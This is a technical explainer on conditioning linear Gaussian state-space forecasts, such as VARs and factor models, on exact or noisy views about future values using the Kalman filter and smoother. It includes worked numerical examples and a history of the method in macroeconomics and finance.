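# Conditioning linear Gaussian state-space forecasts on exact and uncertain views about the future

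## What is a state-space forecast, and what does it mean to condition it?

Conditional forecasting means forecasting several related quantities while taking the future value of one or more of them as given. For example, a forecaster might have a statistical model of output growth, inflation and a short-term interest rate, and use today's data to forecast each series for each coming quarter. The forecaster might then receive a figure for growth in two years' time from a finance ministry's plan, a survey of experts, or a regulator who wants to know how a bank would fare in a recession. A figure like this, supplied from outside the model, is called a view.

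Changing only the model's growth number for that quarter would make the forecast incoherent, because growth, inflation and interest rates have moved together in the past, and the model's coefficients summarise how. If growth in two years will be well below the model's prediction, then inflation will probably differ from its prediction too, and so will growth in the quarters just before and after. Conditioning updates the rest of the forecast to be consistent with the new growth figure. For one wide class of models, this calculation is exact and fairly short.

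### The model

A linear Gaussian state-space model consists of two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + w(t)

y(t) = B x(t) + e(t)

The vector x(t) is the latent state, which holds whatever drives the system at date t, such as the underlying strength of demand, and is not observed directly. The vector y(t) holds the observables, the series that a statistical office or a market publishes. The matrix A determines how the state carries over from one period to the next, and B determines how the state affects the observables. The disturbance w(t) has covariance matrix Q and the measurement error e(t) has covariance matrix R. Both are Gaussian (normally distributed), with mean zero, and independent from one period to the next. Since sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, all the states and observables, past and future, have one joint Gaussian distribution, which everything below relies on.

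The form is less narrow than it looks. A vector autoregression, or VAR, is the workhorse model of macroeconomic forecasting: it predicts each of several series from the recent values of all of them. With two lags,

y(t) = A1 y(t−1) + A2 y(t−2) + u(t),

where u(t) is the forecast error. To put this in state-space form, let the state be the current and the previous values stacked on top of each other, x(t) = (y(t), y(t−1)). The top rows of A then contain A1 and A2, the bottom rows merely copy y(t) into the slot for last period's value, and B picks out the top half of the state. There is no measurement error, so R is zero. Banbura, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *Conditional forecasts and scenario analysis with vector autoregressions for large cross-sections*, write out the general case, in which the model's intercept becomes one more state that never changes.

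Unlike a VAR, in which nothing is really latent, a dynamic factor model explains a large number of series by a few unobserved common factors, plus a remainder specific to each series. The factors make up the state and follow a small VAR. B contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each series responds to each factor, and e(t) is the series-specific remainder. The model's appeal is that it needs far fewer parameters than a large VAR. Banbura and her co-authors count 171 parameters in a VAR with six series and four lags, and about 50,000 with 100 series, which is far more than fifty or sixty years of quarterly data can determine without further assumptions.

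The dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models that many central banks use also fit the linear Gaussian state-space form, provided that the modeller replaces their equations with linear approximations (van Beek, 2020, *Consistent Calibration of Economic Scenario Generators*). A model in which interest rates cannot fall below zero does not fit, because a linear equation with Gaussian errors cannot impose a floor.

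### A three-step example

A model with one state and one observable is enough to follow every calculation by hand:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t), where w(t) has variance 1

y(t) = x(t) + e(t), where e(t) has variance 0.5

For example, x could be underlying growth, measured as a deviation from its long-run average, and y could be the published growth figure, which contains some error. Today is date T, and the forecaster knows that x(T) = 0.

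The forecast for the next three periods starts from that zero. Each period multiplies the expected state by 0.8, so the mean stays at 0, but the variance grows. One step ahead, the only uncertainty is the disturbance, which has variance 1. Two steps ahead, 0.8² = 0.64 of that variance remains and a new disturbance adds 1, so the variance is 0.64 × 1 + 1 = 1.64. Three steps ahead, it is 0.64 × 1.64 + 1 ≈ 2.05. Over longer horizons, it levels off near 2.78.

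The three future states are also correlated with one another, since a disturbance that hits at T+1 is still partly there at T+2 and T+3. The covariance between one step ahead and two steps ahead is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Between two and three steps it is 0.8 × 1.64 = 1.312, and between one and three it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64. Stacking the three states in a single vector z = (x(T+1), x(T+2), x(T+3)) gives the whole forecast in two objects, a mean vector m, here all zeros, and a covariance matrix Sigma:

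| Sigma | x(T+1) | x(T+2) | x(T+3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(T+1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| x(T+2) | 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.312 |
| x(T+3) | 0.64 | 1.312 | 2.05 |

For the observables, measurement error adds 0.5 to each variance, which makes 1.5, 2.14 and 2.55, and leaves the covariances as they are.

Published forecasts usually show only the diagonal of such a matrix, as a band that widens with the horizon. Conditioning uses the off-diagonal entries to update the forecast for one date from information about another. If they were all zero, learning the state at T+2 would not change the forecast for T+1 or T+3.

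### The rule for Gaussian vectors

Suppose a Gaussian vector has two parts, a and b, and somebody learns the value of b. Write m_a and m_b for the means of the two parts, Sigma_aa and Sigma_bb for their covariance matrices, and Sigma_ab for the covariances between them (Sigma_ba is the same block transposed). Then a is still Gaussian, with

mean: m_a + Sigma_ab Sigma_bb⁻¹ (b − m_b)

covariance: Sigma_aa − Sigma_ab Sigma_bb⁻¹ Sigma_ba

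The bracket in the first line is the surprise, the difference between the value of b and its expected value. The matrix in front of it converts that surprise into a revision of the expected value of a. When a and b are single numbers, the matrix is the slope in a regression of a on b, which is their covariance divided by the variance of b. The second line does not involve the value of b, so the remaining uncertainty about a is the same whatever value b takes.

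Without the Gaussian assumption, the first line still gives the linear prediction of a from b with the smallest mean squared error, but a nonlinear prediction may have a smaller error. The second line no longer describes the full distribution of a given b.

### What the filter and the smoother compute

In principle, a forecaster could stack every state and observable from the first date to the last in one vector, call the data b, and apply the conditioning rule. But the vector gets long and Sigma_bb gets large. The Kalman filter and smoother give the same answer by working one period at a time, which keeps the matrices small.

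Write x(t|s) and P(t|s) for the mean and covariance of the state at date t given the measurements up to date s. The filter, which goes back to Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, runs forward. At each date it starts from a prediction based on the past and corrects it with the new measurement:

x(t|t) = x(t|t−1) + K [y(t) − B x(t|t−1)], with K = P(t|t−1) B' [B P(t|t−1) B' + R]⁻¹

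This is the conditioning rule again, with P(t|t−1) B' as the covariance between state and measurement and the matrix in square brackets in K as the variance of the measurement. The filter then multiplies the corrected mean by A to get the next prediction and adjusts the covariance in the same way. When there are no more data, it repeats the prediction step without the correction, which produces the forecast in the table.

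In the example, suppose a period has passed and the statistical office publishes y(T+1) = 1.5. The predicted state was 0 with variance 1, and the predicted measurement had variance 1.5, so K is 1/1.5, or two thirds. The state estimate moves from 0 to 1.0, and its variance drops from 1 to 0.33. The remaining third of the surprise is attributed to measurement error.

The filter never looks back. If the next figure, y(T+2), comes in at 1.8 where the filter predicted 0.8, the estimate of x(T+2) rises to about 1.51. But a strong second figure is also evidence that the first one was not a fluke, and the estimate of x(T+1) ought to rise a little as well. The smoother makes that revision. It starts at the last date with data, N, and works backward:

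x(t|N) = x(t|t) + J [x(t+1|N) − x(t+1|t)], with J = P(t|t) A' P(t+1|t)⁻¹

The bracket is the change that later data make to the estimate of the next period's state, and J is the share of that change applied to the current period's estimate. Here J is 0.22, and the estimate of x(T+1) rises from 1.0 to 1.16 while its variance falls from 0.33 to 0.29. The course chapter *Linear Dynamical Systems* credits this backward pass to Rauch and colleagues in 1965, and Särkkä and Svensson (2023) call it the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*.

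The smoother thus carries information from later dates back to earlier ones, which makes it useful for forecasting with views. The engineers of the 1960s had in mind measurements that had already arrived, but the algebra does not require this.

### How economists came to condition on the future

Every forecast is conditional on past data, but economists use the term "conditional forecast" more narrowly, and their usage has shifted. Waggoner and Zha (1998) point out in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* that the conditions used to concern only exogenous variables, which a model takes as inputs and does not explain. In a VAR, the conditions apply to variables that the model does explain, such as the central bank's interest rate. This is a harder problem because the model already produces a forecast for the variable, and the condition has to replace that forecast.

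The VAR version starts with *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions* by Doan, Litterman and Sims (1983), published in *Econometric Reviews* in 1984. Their model covered ten monthly American series from 1948 onward. Using data to December 1982, it predicted real output growth of 8.8 percent in 1983 and a Treasury bill rate of 8.7 percent. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected growth of 4 percent and a bill rate of 6.8 percent. Doan and colleagues asked what the rest of the economy would most likely look like if the CBO was right about growth, inflation and the bill rate in 1983 and 1984. They found the future shocks with the smallest sum of squares that would produce the CBO's figures, then ran the model forward with those shocks. The model predicted slower money growth under these conditions than in its unconditional forecast.

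They also saw why this can't be done by stepping forward through time in the ordinary way. If money will grow slowly a year or so from now, and slow money growth tends to follow a rise in interest rates by about a year, then interest rates will probably rise soon. A condition on a later month can therefore change the forecast for earlier months. So they worked with all the future months at once. Ten series over 48 months make an unwieldy covariance matrix with 480 rows, which they reduced by keeping only eleven of the 48 horizons. They were already running a Kalman filter in the same paper, but they used it to let the model's coefficients drift over time.

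Within months, Clarida and Coyle (1984) showed in *Conditional Projection by Means of Kalman Filtering* that filtering and smoothing can carry out the projection of Doan and colleagues without the cumbersome matrix inversions. The recursions are also easier to program and to adapt to new constraints, and they give the full covariance matrix of the errors that remain once the constraints hold. Clarida and Coyle proposed using this matrix to test whether a forecast is consistent with the model.

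That last benefit seems to have gone largely unused. Fourteen years later, Waggoner and Zha wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody in the VAR literature had presented conditional forecasts with error bands. Their paper, published in a journal in 1999, supplied the distributions. They proved that, for given model parameters and exact linear conditions, the future shocks are jointly normal, with a mean equal to the least-squares solution of Doan and colleagues. Earlier forecasters had therefore reported the mean path without the spread around it. Waggoner and Zha also gave a simulation method that allows for parameter uncertainty, and it became the standard tool.

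But it required too much computation for large models, so researchers returned to the state-space approach. In a 2015 paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Banbura and her co-authors treated every series whose future is not given as a series with missing data, an "old insight" they credit to Clarida and Coyle. The Kalman filter handles missing data easily, by deleting the rows of the measurement equation that have no data at each date. They applied the method to 26 quarterly euro-area series with two VARs and a dynamic factor model, and got similar scenario results from all three.

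The word "view" comes from finance. Investors had long used Black and Litterman's 1992 formula to combine their opinions about average returns with a market model, but it covered only a single period. Regulators prescribe stress scenarios that run over several years and consist mostly of macroeconomic figures. In 2020, van Beek combined the two approaches by letting an investor state views about future states, observables, shocks or asset returns at any date, each either exact or with a stated uncertainty, and passing them all through the smoother. He objected to an earlier multi-period method because its forecasts ignored views about later dates. Under that method, a view that interest rates will be high in period 5 leaves the forecast for period 4 unchanged, so rates jump suddenly between the two periods, whereas actual rates tend to climb gradually.

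Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026) continue the work on large models in *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*. They trace the field back to the 1984 article and condition a model of 37 US series on paths for the price of oil after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. They use closed-form expressions for the whole future path instead of a filter, and in this respect their method is closer to that of Doan and colleagues than to that of Clarida and Coyle.

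## How is a view about the future written as a measurement?

To process a measurement, the Kalman filter needs its value, the linear combination of states it measures, and the variance of its error. A forecaster's view can supply all three. If the forecaster expects growth of −2 percent in five quarters' time, give or take a percentage point, then the value is −2, the quantity measured is growth in that quarter, and the standard deviation of the error is one percentage point. This measurement differs from an ordinary one only in that its date is in the future.

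### The view equation

For views about date t, the general form is

v(t) = C_x x(t) + C_y y(t) + C_s s(t) + ξ(t), where ξ(t) has mean zero and covariance Omega

The vector v(t) lists the forecaster's values, one for each view. The vector s(t) holds the structural shocks, which are independent disturbances with variance 1 that generate w(t) and e(t). Each row of the C matrices selects or combines the quantities in one view. The error ξ(t) is Gaussian and independent of everything in the model, and Omega is zero for an exact view. The matrices can differ from date to date. With all future quantities stacked in the vector z, the whole set of views becomes v = C z + ξ.

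The example of −2 percent growth comes from van Beek, who puts growth in the second entry of the state. The view then consists of

v(T+5) = −0.02

C_x = (0 1 0 … 0)

Omega = 0.01² = 0.0001

with C_y and C_s equal to zero. Many models measure each series as a deviation from its long-run average, and the forecaster then has to subtract the same average from the view. If growth averages 0.5 percent a quarter, v becomes −0.025.

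A second view about the same quarter adds an entry to v, a row to C_x, and a row and a column to Omega. Suppose inflation is the third entry of the state and the forecaster expects it to be zero, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Then v is (−0.02, 0), the new row is (0 0 1 0 … 0), and the diagonal of Omega contains 0.0001 and 0.000025. The off-diagonal entry is the covariance between the two errors. It should probably not be zero if both figures come from the same person, since someone who misjudges the depth of a recession is likely to misjudge inflation too.

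Forecasters have mostly left Omega at zero. Maih (2010), in *Conditional Forecasts in DSGE Models*, writes that the Kalman filter permits only exact conditions, although a footnote allows for measurement errors in the conditioning information. The filter can handle such errors if they are Gaussian, but no choice of Omega can express the view that growth must lie between 0 and 1 percent.

### What a view can be about

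Van Beek's model covers financial markets as well as the economy. The return on a risk factor, such as the overall stock market, is a mean that depends linearly on the state, f̄ + Γ x(t), plus a disturbance u(t). An asset's mean return equals its exposure β(t) to the factors times their mean returns, plus an asset-specific term α(t). This term fades over time and is included as an additional state. The model gives six kinds of view, all with the same structure. In the table, C is the row vector that selects the quantity the view is about.

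| The view concerns | The view equation becomes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A state | v = C x(t) + ξ | Underlying growth will be 1 percent |
| An observable | v = C [B x(t) + e(t)] + ξ | The published growth figure will be 1 percent |
| A shock | v = C s(t) + ξ | A demand shock of one standard deviation will hit |
| The mean return on a factor | v = C [f̄ + Γ x(t)] + ξ | Stocks will offer an expected return of 5 percent |
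| The realised return on a factor | v = C [f̄ + Γ x(t) + u(t)] + ξ | Stocks will fall by 20 percent that quarter |
| The mean return on an asset | v = C [α(t) + β(t)(f̄ + Γ x(t))] + ξ | One company's shares will offer an expected return of 7 percent |

The difference between mean and realised returns matters a good deal for stocks. When van Beek regressed monthly American stock market returns on the states of a macroeconomic model, the states explained 19 percent of the variation. Most of the variation in realised returns therefore comes from u(t), and a view about one month's return contains little information about the economy. A view about the mean return does not include u(t), so it gives direct information about the state. The distinction matters much less for the general level of interest rates, where the states explained 93 percent of the variation.

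Views have to be linear, but transforming a variable sometimes makes a nonlinear view linear. One of van Beek's scenarios sets the price of a five-year bond, which pays $100 at maturity, to $85 after three years. The logarithm of the price is a linear function of interest rates, although the price itself is not. With two years left, a price of $85 corresponds to a yearly interest rate of about 8.1 percent. The model treats that rate as a weighted sum of three factors that describe the level, slope and curvature of interest rates across maturities, so an exact view on the price is an exact linear view on those factors.

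### Why views usually concern observables

In a VAR the states are the published series, and a forecaster can have an opinion about any of them. Van Beek's factor model instead summarises 120 American series by the central bank's interest rate and five statistical components, and with six lags of each the state has 42 entries. Nobody has an opinion about next year's value of the third component, which has no fixed meaning because a modeller can replace the components with combinations of them, adjust the loadings to match, and get the same forecasts for all 120 series. So the forecaster states a view about industrial production or consumer prices, and the loadings in B convert it into a view about the components.

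The translation brings in some noise. Substituting the measurement equation into an exact view on an observable gives

v = C y(t) = C B x(t) + C e(t)

This is a noisy view on the state, where the noise comes from the model's own measurement error and has covariance C R C'. In the three-step example of the previous section, the measurement error has variance 0.5, so an exact view that published growth will be 1 at T+2 has the same effect on underlying growth, at every date, as a noisy view that underlying growth will be 1 at T+2 with Omega = 0.5. If the view on published growth is itself noisy, its variance is added to that of the measurement error.

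The two views still differ on the published figure at T+2, which the exact view fixes at 1 and the noisy view on the state leaves uncertain. Van Beek's smoother keeps track of this by estimating the disturbances along with the states. The equivalence also requires the measurement error to be independent of the disturbances that move the state. Van Beek's model allows the two to be correlated and uses a version of the filter that accounts for the correlation.

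### Views on shocks

The standard filter uses measurements of the state, so it cannot directly use a view on a shock, which is not part of the state. Camba-Mendez (2012), in *Conditional forecasts on SVAR models using the Kalman filter*, solves this by adding the shock that will hit next period to the state vector, which becomes (x(t), s(t)). The top rows of the new transition matrix contain A and the matrix that turns shocks into movements of x. The bottom rows are zero, because this period's shock does not help to predict the next one. A view on a shock is then an ordinary view on a state, and the forecaster can combine it with views on series, at the same date or at different ones. The causal interpretation of such a view depends on how the modeller has identified the shocks, which is a separate problem.

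Exact views on series and shocks can contradict each other. In the three-step example, x(T) is zero, so x(T+1) equals the first disturbance. A forecaster therefore cannot fix that disturbance at 1 and x(T+1) at 2. Fixing both at 1 is consistent but redundant, and the filter then has to invert a singular matrix. Camba-Mendez gives a general condition in terms of the matrix that links future shocks to future values of the series. The shocks left free must be able to move each fixed series value independently of the others. Adding independent noise to every view makes the filter's matrix invertible, although the views may still conflict.

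### Dates and series without a view

A forecaster rarely has a view on every series at every date. For dates without views, van Beek's matrices have no rows, rather than rows of zeros, and the filter predicts without updating. When there are views on only some series, the method of Banbura and colleagues deletes the rows for the other series, along with the matching rows and columns of the error covariance. Banbura and colleagues took this method from work on data sets whose series end at different dates, which forecasters often face because statistical offices publish some figures months before others.

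Another method keeps all the rows, enters an arbitrary number for each missing value, and gives it a very large error variance. In the three-step example, the state at T+2 has variance 1.64. With an error variance of one million, the filter's gain is 1.64 divided by 1,000,001.64, so the arbitrary number has almost no effect. In exact arithmetic, the result approaches that of deleting the row as the error variance grows, but on a computer it may not. Andrle (2012), in *Understanding DSGE Filters in Forecasting and Policy Analysis*, warns that the method is prone to numerical instability. The matrix that the filter inverts contains both very large and very small numbers, and rounding can destroy the small ones, so deleting rows is safer. Camba-Mendez gets the same effect as deleting them by multiplying the missing rows by zero and using a generalised inverse, which exists even for a singular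 matrix.

### Views about sums over several dates

Many views cover more than one date. Budget plans and surveys often give growth for a whole year, while the model is quarterly. The filter processes one date at a time, and a measurement at date t can only involve the state at date t, so that state must also include its recent past values.

Suppose that in the three-step example a forecaster expects underlying growth to total 3 over the next three periods. The state becomes (x(t), x(t−1), x(t−2)), with transition matrix

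| | x(t) | x(t−1) | x(t−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(t+1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| x(t) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x(t−1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows copy past values, as in a VAR with lags. The view enters at T+3, the first date when the state contains all three periods, with v = 3 and the row (1 1 1). The smoother then spreads the information back over the three periods. If the view concerns published growth, the state must also include past measurement errors, because the sum of the published figures contains them.

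The state of a VAR with enough lags already includes the past values needed to calculate growth over the year. The version by Banbura and colleagues that uses the levels of the series has five quarterly lags, so its state contains the current quarter and the four before it. Growth over the year is the logarithm of output now minus its logarithm four quarters ago, so the selecting row has a 1 in the position for current output, a −1 in the position for output four quarters ago, and zeros elsewhere.

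Calendar-year figures usually compare the average level of output in one year with the average in the year before, which requires more lags. The comparison is approximately a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, each divided by four. Some of those quarters may already be over when the forecaster states the view, but this isn't a problem because the state at date T contains their known values and the view applies only to the remaining quarters.

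Quarterly and annual figures from the same source do not always agree. The American Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes quarterly forecasts for the near future and calendar-year forecasts up to three years ahead. Clark, Ganics and Mertens (2024), in *Constructing Fan Charts from the Ragged Edge of SPF Forecasts*, estimate a full quarterly path of expectations from both. Their model can reproduce the quarterly forecasts exactly, but it gives the annual ones a measurement error that is usually close to zero and occasionally large. Without this error, small inconsistencies between the two could produce wild swings in the quarters that the survey does not cover. The error has fatter tails than a Gaussian, so the model falls slightly outside the framework here, but the same reasoning applies to Gaussian noise.

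### One model for the past and one for the future

Past data and future views measure different things. The published series matter up to date T, and the views matter from T onward. One could put both in a single model with a very long list of measurements, most of them missing at any given date. Van Beek instead splits the calculation:

1. Run the Kalman filter over the historical data, up to the present. The result is the mean x(T|T) and the covariance P(T|T) of the current state.
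2. Set up a second model that runs from T to the forecast horizon. It has the same transition equation as the first and starts from x(T|T) and P(T|T). The view equation replaces the measurement equation.
3. Enter the views as the second model's data, with no rows for dates that have no views.
4. Run the Kalman filter forward through the second model. The estimate for each date now reflects the historical data and all views up to that date.
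5. Run the Kalman smoother backward from the horizon to T. The estimate for each date now reflects the later views too.

The observables and returns follow from the smoothed states and disturbances. The split loses no information, because the past affects the future only through the current state, and the mean and covariance fully describe a Gaussian state. From step 1 onward, the state has to include any lags and past errors that the views require.

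The smoother's last backward step may revise the estimate of the present state, x(T). Suppose the data in the three-step example had left x(T) with a mean of 0 and a variance of one third, instead of determining it exactly. An exact view that x(T+2) will be 1 would then raise the estimate of x(T) to 0.12. Andrle notes that views about the future change historical estimates unless the forecaster sets the variance of the initial state to zero.

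Maih counts re-estimating the initial state as an advantage of the Kalman filter, but whether it is an advantage depends on where the view comes from. If well-informed people surveyed expect strong growth, that is some evidence that the economy is already stronger than the data show. A recession that a regulator prescribes for a stress test is not evidence about the economy today, so in that case it makes more sense to fix the initial state.

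### Views on quantities that nobody observes

Central banks hold views on some latent states, especially the output gap, which no statistical office measures. The output gap is the difference between actual output and potential output, the level that an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. Andrle adds such views to the model as extra measurements, k(t) = K x(t) + ξ(t). This is the view equation, applied to the past and present as well as the future. Central bank modellers call these judgements "filter tunes", and a "hard" tune has no noise.

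Such a judgement has little effect when a model has as many observed series as shocks. Andrle points out that this is true of a well-known model of the American economy by Smets and Wouters. Once the starting point is known, the data determine every shock, so a judgement can do little more than shift that starting point.

The Czech National Bank used a tune of this kind in its forecast of April 2009. The koruna had fallen sharply after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and the bank's estimate of import prices for the first quarter pointed to strong inflation. The staff thought that importers would absorb much of the cost by cutting their margins, so they imposed a value for the shock to import prices while filtering. Brůha, Hlédik and colleagues (2013), in *Incorporating Judgments and Dealing with Data Uncertainty in Forecasting*, report that the forecast implied further cuts in interest rates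 with this judgement and an immediate increase without it. Inflationary pressure turned out even weaker than in the forecast with the judgement.

Surveys about the future can also help estimate a latent state in the present. *Multivariate Filter Estimation of Potential Output for the United States* (Alichi, Bizimana and colleagues, 2017) uses annual data on output, inflation, unemployment and factory capacity in use. When output falls, the model has to divide the fall between a temporary gap, a permanent loss of potential output, and slower potential growth. The latest data often fit all three, so the paper adds Consensus Economics forecasts of output growth in each of the next five years and inflation in the next year. It treats each forecast as the true future value plus an error, whose standard deviation determines how strongly the forecast influences the estimates.

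The growth forecasts help because the three explanations imply different recoveries. If the fall is a gap, output should grow faster than usual for a few years while the gap closes. If the loss is permanent, growth should return to normal with no catching up. If potential growth has slowed, growth should stay low for longer. A survey that predicts several years of fast growth therefore raises the estimated size of today's gap, although nobody asked the respondents about a gap. Alichi and colleagues describe their filter as the "least bad" of several mediocre choices and invite users to add their own judgements. The view equation assumes that the respondents' errors are independent of the model's, but they are unlikely to be fully independent because the respondents read the same output figures that go into the model.

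## How does a view change the forecast's means and covariances?

Once a view has the form v = C z + ξ, the view and the forecast belong to one Gaussian system, and the conditioning rule from the first section applies with z as the unknown part and v as the known part. The rule needs three things. The mean of v is C m, because the view's error has mean zero. The covariance matrix of v is C Sigma C' + Omega, or S + Omega. The covariance between z and v is Sigma C', because the error is independent of everything in the model. Substituting these gives the update:

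new mean = m + Sigma C' (S + Omega)⁻¹ (v − C m)

new covariance = Sigma − Sigma C' (S + Omega)⁻¹ C Sigma

The last factor in the first line, v − C m, is the surprise. Its predicted variance is S + Omega, where S comes from the model's uncertainty and Omega from the view's. Sigma C' contains the covariance of every forecast quantity with every viewed quantity. Multiplying it by (S + Omega)⁻¹ gives the gain, a matrix of regression coefficients. If a future quantity is uncorrelated with every viewed quantity, its coefficients are zero and its forecast does not change.

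The revision is proportional to the surprise, so a view twice as far from the model's forecast moves every mean twice as far. The new covariance does not depend on v, as always in Gaussian conditioning. Subtracting the gain times v from z leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with v and therefore, because the variables are Gaussian, independent of it. Once v is known, this remainder is the only source of uncertainty, and its spread is the same for every value of v. An implausible view therefore narrows the forecast exactly as much as a plausible one, so a narrow band after conditioning is not evidence that the view was plausible.

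This holds for given parameters. When the parameters are uncertain, van Beek computes the update for each set of parameter values in a sample, averages the variances, and adds the variance of the means across the sample. The added term depends on the view's value. If the coefficient in the three-step example is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, and an exact view sets x(T+2) to 2, the mean for the following period is either 1.4 or 1.8, and the total variance is 1.04 instead of 1. If the view sets x(T+2) to 6, the means are 4.2 and 5.4, and the total variance is 1.36.

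### A view of 2 at the second step

In the three-step example, where the unconditioned means are all zero, suppose the view is that x(T+2) will be 2. Then C is (0 1 0), so Sigma C' is the middle column of Sigma, (0.8, 1.64, 1.312), and S is 1.64.

If the view is exact, the gain is this column divided by 1.64, or (0.488, 1, 0.8). Multiplying the gain by the surprise of 2 gives means of 0.976, 2 and 1.6. The variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8²/1.64 = 0.610 at T+1, to zero at T+2, and from 2.05 to 1 at T+3.

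If the view has an error variance of 0.82, the divisor is 2.46. The gain at T+2 is two thirds, so the forecast moves two thirds of the way from 0 to 2. The table also includes an exact view that the published figure y(T+2) will be 2, which has the same effect on the states as a noisy view with Omega = 0.5.

| | x(T+1) | x(T+2) | x(T+3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view: mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No view: variance | 1 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
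| Exact view on the state: mean | 0.976 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Exact view on the state: variance | 0.610 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy view, Omega = 0.82: mean | 0.650 | 1.333 | 1.067 |
| Noisy view, Omega = 0.82: variance | 0.740 | 0.547 | 1.350 |
| Exact view on the published figure: mean | 0.748 | 1.533 | 1.226 |
| Exact view on the published figure: variance | 0.701 | 0.383 | 1.245 |

In all three cases the path starts to rise before the viewed date. A state of 2 at T+2 could come from a large disturbance at T+2 or from one at T+1 that has partly persisted, and the most likely explanation is some of each. With the exact view, the expected disturbance at T+1 is 0.976. This contributes 0.8 × 0.976 = 0.78 to the state at T+2, and the expected disturbance at T+2 contributes the other 1.22.

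The uncertainty narrows around the viewed date and then widens again. An exact view on the whole state gives the same forecast for later dates as observing a state of 2 at T+2. The means decay to 1.6, 1.28 and so on, and the variances restart at 1 and then grow to 1.64 and 2.05. The view also reduces the covariance between T+1 and T+3 from 0.64 to zero, because x(T+1) gives no further information about x(T+3) once x(T+2) is known. Under the noisy view, a covariance of 0.213 remains.

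The view on the published figure moves the state by only 1.533. The update attributes the other 0.467 to measurement error at T+2, which does not carry over to other periods.

### Other series

The same column of covariances is used to revise forecasts of series outside the view. Suppose that inflation in the example equals half the state plus an independent error with variance 0.3. The covariance between inflation in period T+2 and x(T+2) is 0.5 × 1.64 = 0.82, so an exact view of 2 raises expected inflation by 0.82/1.64 × 2 = 1. The variance of inflation falls from 0.71 to 0.3, the variance of the independent error.

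In a large model, one view can move dozens of series this way. Banbura and colleagues raised next quarter's world output growth 0.1 percentage points above its forecast and left every other series and quarter free. In their euro-area models, world output keeps rising for about a year before drifting back, and euro-area output follows it closely. Consumer prices peak after about a year. Short-term interest rates rise more than long-term ones, so the gap between them shrinks at first. Because the update is linear, a scenario ten times as large would multiply these responses by ten.

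Van Beek's two applications use more distant views. The first is the bond scenario of the previous section, in which the price of $85 after three years is near the fifth percentile of the unconditional forecast. In the forecast conditioned on this price, the central bank's interest rate climbs beforehand and industrial production is below the baseline. The band around the bond's price shrinks to zero at three years. The second application sets growth to −2 percent and inflation to zero in a single quarter five years ahead. Forecast interest rates fall well before that quarter and recover afterwards, and forecast growth is above the baseline just after it.

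The directions of these movements depend on Sigma, which is estimated from the sample. In the bond scenario, the stock in van Beek's model dips around the same date as the bond. He notes that stocks and bonds mostly moved together in his sample, which ended in 2001, but have tended to move in opposite directions in more recent data. With a newer sample, the same view might well have pushed the stock up.

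### The precision form

There is another way to write the update, in terms of precisions, which are inverse covariance matrices:

new covariance = (Sigma⁻¹ + C' Omega⁻¹ C)⁻¹

new mean = new covariance × (Sigma⁻¹ m + C' Omega⁻¹ v)

The precisions of the forecast and the view add, and the new mean is the average of the two, weighted by precision. At T+2 in the example, the model's precision is 1/1.64 = 0.61 and the noisy view's precision is 1/0.82 = 1.22. The view is twice as precise as the model, so it gets two thirds of the weight. The new variance is 1/(0.61 + 1.22) = 0.547, as in the table.

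People in finance usually write the Black–Litterman formula this way, as Abdelhakmi and Lim (2024) do in *A Multi-Period Black-Litterman Model*. Van Beek's smoother uses the covariance form. He converts one form into the other with the Woodbury identity, a rule for inverting a sum of matrices, to show that the smoother includes the Black–Litterman formula as a special case.

The covariance form inverts a matrix with one row per view, so it suits a forecaster with a few views about a large system. It also accepts Omega = 0. The precision form inverts a matrix with one row for every quantity in z, which sounds worse. But in a model where each period depends only on a few earlier ones, most of the entries of Sigma⁻¹ are zero. For the three-step example,

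| Sigma⁻¹ | x(T+1) | x(T+2) | x(T+3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(T+1) | 1.64 | −0.8 | 0 |
| x(T+2) | −0.8 | 1.64 | −0.8 |
| x(T+3) | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |

The zeros in the corners of Sigma's inverse mean that x(T+1) and x(T+3) are independent once x(T+2) is known. Sigma itself has no zeros. The noisy view adds 1.22 to the middle entry of the inverse and leaves its other entries unchanged.

With exact views, Omega⁻¹ does not exist. Replacing it with a pseudo-inverse removes the view from the formula, because the pseudo-inverse of zero is zero. *Mathematically equivalent approaches for equality constrained Kalman Filtering* (2009) avoids this by applying the pseudo-inverse to a larger system that includes the constraints as separate equations.

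When an exact view fixes individual entries of z, a simpler method is to delete the rows and columns of those entries from Sigma⁻¹. The remaining matrix is the precision matrix of the free entries after conditioning. *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for vector autoregressions. In the example above, deleting the middle row and column leaves a diagonal matrix with entries 1.64 and 1, so the variances are 1/1.64 = 0.610 and 1, the same as before. The deleted column gives the means, 0.8 × 2/1.64 = 0.976 and 0.8 × 2/1 = 1.6.

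In a simulation study, Chan and colleagues found that this method gave exactly the same forecasts and bands as three others, including those of Waggoner and Zha and of Banbura and colleagues. Chan and colleagues' general formula also contains a matrix called Omega, but their Omega is the covariance that the viewed quantities must have after conditioning, which is a different kind of view. The two kinds are the same when Omega is zero.

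### The same answer from the filter and the smoother

*Conditionally linear, matrix normal state space models* (Creal, Medeiros and Sarlo, 2026) describes the Kalman filter and its relatives as a recursive application of the conditioning rule. Readers can follow the recursion by hand for the noisy view.

1. At T+1 there is no view. The filter keeps its prediction, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. At T+2 the prediction has mean 0 and variance 1.64. The gain is 1.64/2.46, or two thirds, so the mean becomes 1.333 and the variance 0.547.
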